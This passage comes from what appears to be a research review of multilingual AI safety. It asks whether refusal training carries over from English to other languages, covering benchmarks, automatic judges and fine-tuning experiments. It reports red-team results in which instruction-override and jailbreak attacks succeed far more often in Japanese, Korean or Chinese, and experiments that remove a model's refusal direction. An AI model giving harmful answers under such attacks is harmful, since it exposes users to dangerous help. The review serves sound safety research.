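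The annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. The share of acceptable answers differs from a refusal rate because some prompts were innocent and a model can respond safely to a dubious request without declining it. Vij and colleagues do not say which model is which. Model A averaged 85.1% acceptable answers and Model B 73.7%, and every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of English.

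That gap is much smaller than the one Aziz and colleagues found, probably in part because the measures differed and because only one of the ten languages, Swahili, is in their low-resource tier. Even in Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category of harm. In the joint test, as in the PolyRefuse results, the choice of model can therefore matter as much as the choice of language.

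The gap also depends on the kind of harm. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. English was about 8 points behind the best language for Model A and 14 points behind for Model B. French and English differed by only about 1% overall, but the models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points better in English on attempts to override their instructions.

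Those override attempts produced the clearest disadvantage outside English. In the Japanese team's analysis, the attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. The Korean team found 127 cases in which the models' answers in Korean and English differed in substance. In 98 of them the attack succeeded only in Korean, and in the other 29 it succeeded only in English.

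A general weakness in recognising harm outside English would not by itself explain why results on privacy were worse in English. The coverage account is consistent with this pattern, because developers may have trained some kinds of refusal more thoroughly than others. But the account is weakened by its flexibility, since almost any pattern across topics would fit some guess about undisclosed training data.

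The annotators also saw problems with helpfulness that a refusal rate doesn't measure. Some Swahili answers mixed Swahili with English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question. In one part of the Japanese test, 62% of the answers were in English. Farsi refusals often came with reasons or alternatives, but the annotators judged this supporting information to be better in English.

Vij and colleagues present these findings as indicative. The results come from one run per language, with few annotators in most languages. The Japanese team notes that annotators could see which model had written an answer and what the automatic judge had decided, which may have influenced them. In the Korean test, four reviewers sometimes disagreed substantially and occasionally changed their minds on a second reading.

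### Machine translation

Translation errors could create a false gap in refusal rates between English and other languages. If Google Translate obscured the harmful part of a request, a model that answered it would be counted as failing to refuse, even though the request it received was no longer clearly harmful.

Aziz and colleagues checked whether translation had changed the requests' meaning by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals, using software that scores similarity of meaning, where 100 is a perfect match. Harmful requests scored between 93.2 and 96.4 in high-resource languages other than English, and between 88.1 and 94.5 in low-resource ones. They scored lower than harmless requests in all 22 translated languages, so translation may have made some of them less harmful.

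However, refusal rates do not follow translation quality. Khmer had the lowest translation score, yet Llama refused more harmful requests in Khmer than in any other low-resource language. Amharic scored much better, but Llama and Qwen both refused almost nothing in it. Poor translation may widen the refusal gap, but by this measure it cannot explain which languages have one.

The check does not measure whether a translation sounds natural or whether the harm means the same thing in another culture, as Aziz and colleagues point out. A translation system could produce awkward Khmer and then recover the original English from it, which would give a high score to a sentence that no Khmer speaker would write. Models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so unnatural phrasing could make a request harder for them to recognise.

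### Automatic judges

The two PolyRefuse studies tested the same three models on translations of the same English requests, so readers can compare their judges. Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English and judged them with WildGuard, while Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. Below, "not refused" means 100% minus the refusal rate.

| Model and language | Complied, in Wang and colleagues | Not refused, in Aziz and colleagues |
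|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma, Yoruba | 56.6% | 33.4% |
| Llama, English | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| Llama, Japanese | 25.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama, Yoruba | 82.9% | 79.2% |

The two studies' results differ widely. Wang and colleagues report much lower safety for Gemma in Yoruba than Aziz and colleagues do, but the reverse is true for Llama in Japanese. Gemma's gap between English and Yoruba is about 56 points in one study and 31 in the other. Both studies find that Yoruba is the worst of the 14 shared languages for every model. The studies therefore give much stronger evidence that this gap exists than of how large it is.

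Another possible cause, besides the judges, is that the studies generated the answers differently. Aziz and colleagues stopped each answer after 128 tokens. Many models split words in less common scripts into more tokens, so the same limit could cut off an Amharic answer much earlier than an English one. An answer that opened with a warning might then end before it reached anything harmful, and the judge could reasonably call it a refusal.

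In the audit by Aziz and colleagues, human annotators judged that more than a fifth of the answers GPT-4o-mini had counted as refusals were not refusals. The annotators read machine translations alongside the original answers, so translation errors may have affected their labels too.

In the joint test, the direction of the automatic judge's error changed with the language. On 400 Japanese answers from one model, people counted 152 refusals and the judge counted only 67. In Swahili, the judge counted significantly more refusals than people did, so no single correction could fix both results. Disagreement about labels was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Swahili was among the languages at 5% or less, so a language with plenty of web text is evidently not always easier to judge.

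The judge accepted 40 of the 81 Japanese answers from that model that people found unacceptable. Vij and colleagues found that judges often failed when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information. A study that relies on such a judge may overestimate safety most in the languages where models tend to answer this way.

### Harm as English speakers imagine it

PolyRefuse measures how models respond to dangers that appear in English test sets. People who speak Javanese or Yoruba may ask about other things, and their laws and customs may differ. In the joint test, for example, the Canadian team found that some prompts treated T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright. Its copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a model that helped with the poem there would have done nothing wrong.

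Aziz and colleagues also tested their models on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers wrote or edited the requests, which cover local religious, ethnic and political sensitivities. Qwen refused 6.0% of them, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. Gemma's refusal rate had averaged 70.3% on the translated PolyRefuse requests in low-resource languages.

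This comparison does not show that Indonesian languages cause the failures, because IndoSafety contains many requests about privacy, misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots, which are less blatant than requests about weapons. The models might have refused few of them in English too. But the results show that a model's refusal rate on English-style dangers can be a poor guide to how it handles dangers that local speakers consider important.

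Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tried to measure the gap with requests written directly in four West African languages. He tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests in each language and matched each request with an English one that had the same harmful purpose. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers and little presence in language research.

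The English requests were blunt, while those in the West African languages came with a cultural setting, so the matched comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of the setting. Faruna concludes that language matters more, but separating the two would require English requests with the same setting or blunt requests in the West African languages.

The refusal counts could also be wrong in either direction. The software looked for English phrases that models commonly use when they decline, so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. It also treated answers shorter than 20 words as likely refusals, which could inflate the refusal rate. The test included no harmless requests, so it does not measure selectivity.

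With 14 requests per language, each answer changes the refusal rate by about 7 points. If the model refused 5 of 14 requests in Igala, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from roughly 13% to 65%. The drop from English is too large to dismiss as sampling error, but the ranking of the four languages is uncertain. That weakens Faruna's argument that refusals decline as a language's presence in training data declines, because the argument depends on the ranking.

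Faruna also proposes a measure called Refusal Centroid Drift, the share of English refusals that a model loses in another language:

RCD = 1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English).

For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90 ≈ 0.61. The published value is 0.55, which is 90% minus 35%, and the values for the other three languages follow the same pattern. The measure uses only refusal rates, so despite its name it provides no evidence about where a model represents refusal internally.

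### Frontier models

Most of the models so far are small, and all are older than the systems that companies now sell. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models in 18 languages in January 2026. But its multilingual test asked each model to judge whether a prompt or an answer was safe, so it did not measure refusal.

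They scored these judgements with F1, which combines precision (the share of items flagged as unsafe that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect judge scores 1. On harmful prompts from PolyGuardPrompt, a general test in 17 languages, the five models' averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.85. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.88 in English and between 0.84 and 0.87 in every other language. Strong models can apparently recognise common kinds of harm about equally well in all 17 languages, but the test doesn't include any of the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues studied.

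Scores fell on ML-Bench, a set of prompts in 13 languages that reflects the regulations and safety guidelines of particular countries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.69, down from 0.85 on the general test. Its score in English also fell, from 0.90 to 0.70, so the local rules, rather than the language, seem to have caused most of the difficulty.

Ma and colleagues also publish a leaderboard on which GPT-5.2 scores 77.5% for "multilingual safety". This figure is an average of F1 scores, not the share of harmful requests the model refused. Judging content is a different task from declining a request, and a model could do the first well and still fail at the second, a failure the weak-link account predicts.

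In one attack from their separate jailbreak tests, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe responses 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. Chinese is a high-resource language, but plentiful text did not protect the model in this case. A single attack is weak evidence of how a model treats ordinary requests.

Developers' reports offer little evidence about low-resource languages. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely declined benign requests and that it responded harmlessly to harmful ones slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 did. The summary does not break these results down by language.

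A commercial product may also refuse for reasons unrelated to how its model learned to refuse. Anthropic found that safety instructions placed before the conversation on its website improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. With Claude Fable 5.2, separate classifiers block some requests about cybersecurity and biology, and another model answers them instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If such a classifier worked better in English than in Yoruba, users would see a refusal gap even if the underlying model had none. Open models without these additions are weaker, but they give clearer evidence about how a model's own refusals carry over.

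Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It found minimal differences between the languages in how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues place all seven languages in their high or medium tiers. In their study, Gemma refused between 88.3% and 97.9% of harmful requests in these languages, but only 54.9% in Burmese.

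## Experiments that train a behaviour in one language and test it in others

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a finished model's refusal in Swahili carried over from English or came from Swahili training examples. In a training experiment, researchers choose the examples, tune a model in one or a few languages, and test it in others.

The helpfulness experiments described here date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. The refusal experiments extend into 2026.

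### Helping, tuned in a single language

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) started from PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They took 4,640 English requests with good answers, on subjects such as how to keep a dog hydrated, and used Google Translate to translate the set into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. They then tuned 12 models, one per language, and tested each in all 12 languages.

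A larger PaLM 2 model compared each answer with the one from the model tuned in the test language, scoring 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. An average of 50% therefore means that tuning in a foreign language worked as well as tuning in the test language.

Some of each model's helpfulness carried over to the other languages. The model tuned in English did best. The one tuned in Hindi had the lowest average score but still scored above 30% in 9 of the 11 other languages. The team read the answers and found that the models consistently replied in the language of the request, which InstructGPT often failed to do. They suspect that PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining explains the difference.

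The team next replaced 1% of the English examples, about 40, with examples in the other 11 languages, three or four per language. This substantially raised scores in those languages. They then mixed only five other languages into the English set, and scores also rose in Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese, none of which appeared in the tuning data.

The rules "answer requests" and "answer English requests" fit an all-English tuning set equally well. A handful of examples in other languages is probably enough because they rule out the second. On the two-representations account, refusal training in English is ambiguous in the same way. If so, a few dozen refusals in other languages might help a lot too.

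A model could score 50% in Swahili by matching a Swahili-tuned model that was also poor. Native speakers confirmed that the single-language models gave good answers in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew, but nobody checked Swahili. It is the only one of the 12 languages that Aziz and colleagues place in their low-resource tier. Shaham and colleagues also found no significant link between transfer and a language's share of the pretraining data, but they chose their languages from the 50 most common in that data, which leaves out the languages where a link would be easiest to see.

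### What carries over and what does not

PaLM 2 was pretrained on a great deal of text in many languages, while Meta's Llama 2 was pretrained mostly on English. To test whether helpfulness also transfers in Llama 2, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, tuned it on English examples alone and tested it in French, Portuguese and Russian. Fluent speakers graded the answers from 0 to 2 on several criteria. The table gives the 13-billion-parameter model's scores after tuning on either Dolly (15,000 English examples) or LIMA (1,000 English examples).

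| Criterion | 15,000 examples: English | 15,000 examples: other languages | 1,000 examples: English | 1,000 examples: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| Correct language | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.25 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.83 | 1.16 |

With the larger set, the model usually answered in the right language and in good prose, but it made more factual errors. It explained the rules of games popular in the United States well in English but often made them up in the other languages, so it was failing to use knowledge it had. Adding translated examples to the tuning data made the model answer in the right language more often but did not make its answers more accurate.

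Training on LIMA, the smaller set, worked nearly as well as training on Dolly in English but far worse in other languages, so an English test would not have revealed the problem. This result supports the coverage account, because helpfulness itself failed to transfer when there were few English examples. However, size may not explain the whole difference, because the sets also differ in style. Crowd workers wrote Dolly, while LIMA's compilers selected material from various existing sources.

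How well helpfulness transfers also depends partly on the learning rate, a setting engineers choose that controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. When Chirkova and Nikoulina raised it tenfold, the model overfitted to English and more often answered in the wrong language.

*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) focused on the language of the answer. The researchers tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 English conversations, then replaced some of these with conversations in other languages, 200 at a time. GPT-3.5 rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 6, and an answer in the wrong language automatically received 1.

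Adding one tuning language to English greatly improved scores in high- and medium-resource languages, and the gains levelled off at three tuning languages, including English. Including the test language among them made no substantial difference. Much of the improvement probably came from models answering in the right language, since answers in the wrong one automatically scored 1.

In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, by contrast, scores stayed low however many languages the team added. The answers were in the right language and looked convincing at first, but most were nonsense. The model had learned to respond in these languages but couldn't say anything useful in them. Kew and colleagues class all three as low-resource because Llama 2's pretraining data contained so little of them. Aziz and colleagues, who classify languages by their share of the web, put Greek and Hindi in their middle tier,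 so a language's tier can depend on the model.

Helpfulness trained in another language can also carry over to English. In *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2024) took mT5, a model pretrained on 101 languages, and tuned versions of it on either 51 Korean datasets or 62 English ones. They tested each version in the other language on kinds of task it had not been trained on. Both did clearly better than the untuned model, and on several tasks they came close to a model tuned in the test language. Han and colleagues conclude that training on relevant tasks matters more than training in the test language. Their tasks were standard ones, such as summarising a text or judging its sentiment, which are narrower than the open-ended help people want from an assistant.

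### Following instructions with little or no tuning

The default account holds that a tuned model helps unless something stops it. If this tendency to help came from pretraining, an untuned model should already attempt most requests. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on this in *The Language Barrier*. They gave harmful requests to Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) before any tuning, and to the chat version that Meta had tuned to be helpful and safe. The requests were in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu).

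They report a following rate, which is the share of replies that address the request by answering or refusing, and a harmful rate, which is the share of those on-topic replies that are harmful. Multiplying the averages gives the approximate share of all requests that received each kind of reply.

| Version of Llama 2 | Languages | Refused | Answered harmfully | Off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | High-resource | 7% | 26% | 67% |
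| Untuned | Low-resource | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Meta's chat version | High-resource | 58% | 32% | 9% |
| Meta's chat version | Low-resource | 16% | 21% | 63% |

The untuned model engaged with about a third of requests in high-resource languages, which fits OpenAI's view that tuning unlocks abilities already present. But it went off topic in the rest, so it was not helpful by default. Shaham and colleagues also compared their tuned models with untuned PaLM 2 and found that tuning in any one language greatly improved answers across languages. Tuning therefore creates most of the disposition to help, although it may not need much data. In Chirkova and Nikoulina's experiment, Llama 2 was nearly as helpful in English after tuning on 1,000 examples as on 15,000.

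The chat version's results are harder to explain with the default account. If helping had become the default in every language but refusing had not carried over, harmful answers should have become much more common in the low-resource languages. They rose only from 20% to 21% of requests, and most replies were still off topic. The chat version answered a smaller share of requests harmfully in these languages than in the high-resource ones. Its harmful rate is higher in the low-resource languages (57.0% against 35.6%) because that rate excludes off-topic replies.

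Meta's tuning therefore carried over neither helpfulness nor refusals for this model and these languages. GPT-4, a stronger model, stayed on topic in 65% to 82% of cases across nine low-resource languages, so its willingness to attempt a task carried over much better. Between 25% and 38% of its on-topic replies were harmful.

These figures come only from harmful requests. A program also translated the replies into English before GPT-4 classified them, and a bad translation could make a relevant answer in Kamba look irrelevant.

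### Training a model to avoid toxic text

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* contains the clearest case of restraint spreading from English. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model. Each training example has a prompt *x*, a preferred text *y*⁺ and a rejected text *y*⁻. In simplified form, training reduces

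−log σ(log P(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log P(*y*⁻ | *x*)),

where σ is the same logistic function that turns reward scores into preferences. The loss shrinks as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

The researchers used 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same opening. To test the result, they gave models text openings in 17 languages and generated 25 short continuations of each. In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

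Larger models improved less. The figure fell from 64.2% to 20.1% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and from 56.8% to 23.2% in Aya-23, a multilingual model of the same size. The researchers think this is because they adjusted fewer than 2% of the larger models' trainable parameters but retrained mGPT in full.

The improvement also varied by language. In mGPT, it was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, and largest in Germanic and Romance languages such as Dutch and Spanish. The proposed explanation is that English tuning makes a small set of neurons that promote toxic words in many languages less active. How strongly a Korean prompt activates those neurons depends on how closely the model's representation of Korean matches its representation of English. This would explain the link between sentence matching and transfer described earlier, which had a correlation of 0.73 in mGPT (1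 would be a perfect linear relation). The four languages that improved least also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining and are less similar to English, so the experiment cannot show which of these two factors matters more.

Avoiding toxic text is easier to learn than refusing a request. A model can learn to make abusive words less likely whatever the prompt, and this does little harm to its replies to harmless prompts, which seldom call for abuse. To refuse selectively, a model has to recognise harm even in a polite request, such as one for help forging a bank letter. It also has to write a different kind of reply instead of doing the task, whereas a detoxified model continues the text in milder language.

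Avoiding toxicity resembles helping more than refusing in that it can apply to every prompt. The result shows that restraint trained in English can carry over to other languages, but it is much weaker evidence about restraint that depends on recognising a harmful purpose.

### Refusal training in equal amounts

Shen and colleagues trained models on harmful requests, using English examples about safety and ethics from a public collection. They translated the examples into the other nine languages in the Llama 2 test and fine-tuned the base model on all ten languages at once, so each language contributed the same examples. If refusals lagged in low-resource languages only because those languages had too few such examples, equal data should have closed the gap.

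Tuning widened the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Before tuning, the harmful rate was 77.4% in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. Training the model to imitate good answers lowered the rates to 57.4% and 70.6%, while reinforcement learning lowered them only to 66.0% and 78.0%. The reward model used for reinforcement learning partly explains the weaker result. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones, where guessing would give 50%. It therefore gave no useful training signal in languages such as Hausa and Igbo.

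Tuning in one language at a time gave similar results. Examples in a high-resource language helped only other high-resource languages, and examples in a low-resource language did not help even that language.

The team concludes that the problem starts in pretraining. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, repeats this conclusion but cites the team for it, so it is not independent support. The review does confirm that researchers in 2026 still describe safety training in English as transferring unreliably.

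The team's own check on pretraining is weak. They repeated the experiment with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra pretraining left the gap between them unchanged.

Poor translation could also explain the failure in Kamba. The same program translated the training examples and the test requests, and if it translated badly into Kamba, the model had worse training data in Kamba than in the other languages, despite having the same amount. Even so, the failure counts against the simplest coverage account, in which a language needs only its own share of refusal examples.

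### Refusing, tuned in English alone

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports a more hopeful result in 12 European languages. Its dataset, RefusEU, gives each harmful request a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to reject. The researchers started with copies of Llama 3.1 that answered most harmful requests because others had removed the refusal direction. They then retrained these models with DPO on either 2,889 English pairs or 2,889 pairs in each of the 12 languages.

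The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The study's higher-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and its lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Model | Retraining | Higher-resource | Lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 59.8% | 59.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | English only | 1.8% | 3.3% |
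| 8 billion parameters | All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| 70 billion parameters | None | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| 70 billion parameters | English only | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | All 12 languages | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The table mostly shows that English-only training transferred to other languages. A few thousand English pairs removed about 87% of the larger model's harmful answers in the lower-resource group and about 94% of the smaller model's. The researchers stress that English-only training was insufficient, and the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training the larger model in all 12 languages worked better, but this may be partly because that training set was 12 times the size of the English one.

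The team also trained the smaller model separately in each language. In 7 of the 11 languages other than English, the English-trained model gave fewer harmful answers than the model trained in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the English-trained model answered 6.2% of requests harmfully, compared with 8.1% for the Latvian-trained model. Transfer in the opposite direction was poor, and the Latvian-trained model still answered 35.0% of the English requests harmfully. These results are hard to reconcile with the strict two-representations account, because a behaviour tied to its training language should be strongest in that language.

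Some of the smaller model's success may come from not answering in the user's language. After English-only training, the share of its answers in the user's language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal of a Slovak request counts as safe, and if the model tends to switch to English, it is using the language in which it learned to refuse. The larger model almost always answered in the user's language, which may be why its English-only training left more failures.

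Other features of the design also favour transfer. The models had been through Meta's full safety training before the refusal direction was removed, so training on the English pairs may have re-enabled an existing multilingual ability to refuse. The test requests covered the same crimes and styles as the training set, and every preferred answer in RefusEU is a refusal. The researchers checked fluency and scores on a knowledge exam, which barely changed, but their main results do not include how often the models refused harmless requests, so it is unknown whether the models refuse selectively.

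### Translating the requests but not the answers

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, tested languages with much less text online. They trained two finished models with DPO on English safety examples and measured the share of safe answers in ten languages. Both models scored above 92% in Chinese, Russian, Japanese and Arabic before this training. The table shows results for English and the five languages the team calls low-resource. "Added prompts" means English training plus translated requests.

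| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: before | English only | Added prompts | Gemma-2-9B: before | English only | Added prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 95.6% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| Urdu | 33.9% | 50.6% | 92.8% | 93.9% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| Pashto | 21.1% | 30.0% | 91.1% | 41.1% | 48.7% | 95.0% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% | 18.9% | 16.6% | 95.0% |
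| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 94.4% | 90.9% | 95.6% |

Training in English helped Qwen noticeably in Bengali and Urdu but hardly at all in Swahili. Gemma scored so high in most languages before the training that it had little room to improve. It had plenty of room in Kurdish but did not improve there.

The "added prompts" method trains the model to represent a request in the same way in every language. For each request, the team takes the model's activations at the end of each translation, converts them to vectors of length 1, and places the vectors side by side in a matrix. The singular values of that matrix, *a*₁ ≥ *a*₂ ≥ …, measure how much of it lies along each independent direction. If ten vectors all lie along one line, *a*₁ is √10 and the rest are 0. If all ten are at right angles, every value is 1. Training adds the penalty

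−log [exp(*a*₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ/τ)],

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the penalty responds. The penalty is small when *a*₁ dominates, which means that the translations point along a common direction. The model never sees a model answer in Swahili or Kurdish, only the requests.

Both models then gave safe answers more than 90% of the time in all ten languages. Safety also improved in languages outside the training set. On MultiJail, a separate collection of harmful requests, Qwen's rate of harmful answers in Javanese fell from 10.2% to 4.1% with English training and to 0.3% with added prompts.

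If these figures are right, a model does not need examples of refusing in each language. It can apply what it learned from English answers once it treats a Swahili request like its English equivalent. This fits explanations in which the model fails before the refusal, either in recognising harm or in passing that signal on. The result does not quite rule out a habit of refusing that is tied to English, because the method may make Swahili requests look English enough to trigger that habit.

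The Swahili figures are suspect, however, because the two tests seem to disagree. Before any extra training, Qwen gave safe answers to 6.1% of Swahili requests on the main test, but harmful answers to only 30.8% on MultiJail. The mismatch is even stranger for a method introduced in *MPO* (2025), which trains a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as it does in its strongest language. After training with Bu and colleagues' version of this method, Qwen gave safe answers to 4.4% of Swahili requests on the main test and harmful answers to 0.3% on MultiJail. *MPO* reports better results than earlier methods, and Bu and colleagues note that their training data may have put the method at a disadvantage, but that cannot explain why the same trained model looks almost wholly unsafe on one test and almost wholly safe on the other.

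*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also finds that existing methods work less well in Swahili and Javanese. However, it notes that models with a weak command of such languages produce invalid text, which its scoring counts as a successful attack. If something similar happened here, part of the jump from 7% to 93% could reflect clear refusals replacing gibberish.

As in the European experiment, the main results do not include how often the models refuse harmless requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything in Kurdish would score very well. The team also tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions in several languages. Gemma's average rose from 49.3% to 54.6% and Qwen's fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, so neither model had stopped working, but multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a model refuses ordinary requests.

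In both studies, English training spread less well in the larger models. Bu and colleagues found that it raised Qwen's rate of safe answers in Swahili by 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 11 points at 3 billion and 1 point at 7 billion. They suggest that small models have to share their internal space between languages, while larger ones have room for a separate area for each. That would make the two-representations account more plausible as models grow. The evidence so far comes from only two model families, and in the European case the smaller model's tendency to switch to English may explain the difference.

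### Which languages each study tested

| Study | Behaviour | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|
| Shaham and colleagues | Helping | Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili |
| Chirkova and Nikoulina | Helping | English, French, Portuguese, Russian |
| Kew and colleagues | Helping | English, German, French, Swedish, Chinese, Spanish, Russian, Italian, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Korean, Finnish, Hungarian, Norwegian, Bulgarian, Slovenian, Greek, Hindi, Icelandic (not all on every task) |
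| Han and colleagues | Standard language tasks | English, Korean |
| *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* | Avoiding toxic text | 17 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish |
| Shen and colleagues | Refusing | English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian, Urdu |
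| *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* | Refusing | English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian, Latvian |
| Bu and colleagues | Refusing | English, Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto, Kurdish; also Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese on MultiJail |

Almost all the successes in carrying over helpfulness come from languages with plenty of text, while the worst failures to refuse come from Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Kurdish and Swahili. Comparing these results therefore means comparing languages as much as behaviours.

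The contrast fades in French and Portuguese, which appear in experiments on both behaviours with English-only training. Chirkova and Nikoulina's Llama 2 kept about three quarters of its English helpfulness score across French, Portuguese and Russian. In the European experiment, English refusal training cut the smaller Llama's harmful answers from 49.7% to 4.3% in French and from 70.2% to 0.4% in Portuguese. These results don't suggest that refusing transferred worse than helpfulness, though the models and scales differ too much to say that it transferred better.

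Helpfulness, like refusal, carries over badly to languages the model handles poorly. Llama 2 wrote nonsense in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, and its chat version went off topic in most replies in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. Only the Swahili results suggest that helpfulness carries over better than refusals. PaLM 2 became more helpful in Swahili after tuning in other languages, while Qwen barely became safer in Swahili after tuning in English. However, these are different models, and the Swahili scores in both studies are open to doubt.

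At least part of the asymmetry is still real, because Aziz and colleagues found it when comparing the two behaviours in the same finished models and languages. But their comparison cannot show whether the behaviours would transfer differently after equal training.

None of the studies described here trains both helpfulness and refusal on matched data. Shen and colleagues come closest, since they used the same translated examples in ten languages, but almost all of those examples taught restraint. Meta trained its chat model both to help and to refuse, but did not disclose the languages or sources of its safety data. The other experiments differ in model, method and number of examples, from 1,000 requests to more than 30,000 pairs. None of them repeats the 40-example experiment with refusals, which would mean adding a few dozen refusals in other languages to a large English set that also contained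 ordinary requests for the model to answer.

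## Whether languages share one refusal mechanism

Training experiments show which refusals carry over to other languages, but not whether a refusal in French and one in Yoruba come from the same mechanism in the model. To study that, researchers record a model's activations while it processes requests in different languages, then alter those activations and see how its answers change.

### Activations, directions and scores

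For each token in a text, a model keeps a list of numbers called activations. In a model with several billion parameters, the list is thousands of numbers long. Each layer uses the list to compute new values and adds them to the numbers already there, so changing the list at one layer affects everything the model computes afterwards.

A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space. Suppose for simplicity that each list has only two numbers, and that harmful English requests average (5, 4) while harmless ones average (2, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A request's score is its projection onto this direction, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A new request at (4, 2) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, which is between the harmless average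 of 1.2 and the harmful average of 6.2.

Now suppose that in another language harmful requests average (8, 1) and harmless ones (6.5, −1). Both points are some way from the English ones because activations also reflect the language of the text. But the difference between them is (1.5, 2), which points the same way as the English difference and is half as long. Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is 1 despite the difference in length, so two languages can share a direction even when the signal along it is much weaker in one of them.

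To test whether a direction causes refusals, researchers scale it and add it to the model's activations at one layer. In the example, adding (3, 4) moves the average activation for harmless English requests from (2, 0) to (5, 4), the average for harmful ones. If the model then refuses harmless requests, the direction can produce refusal.

### The result in English

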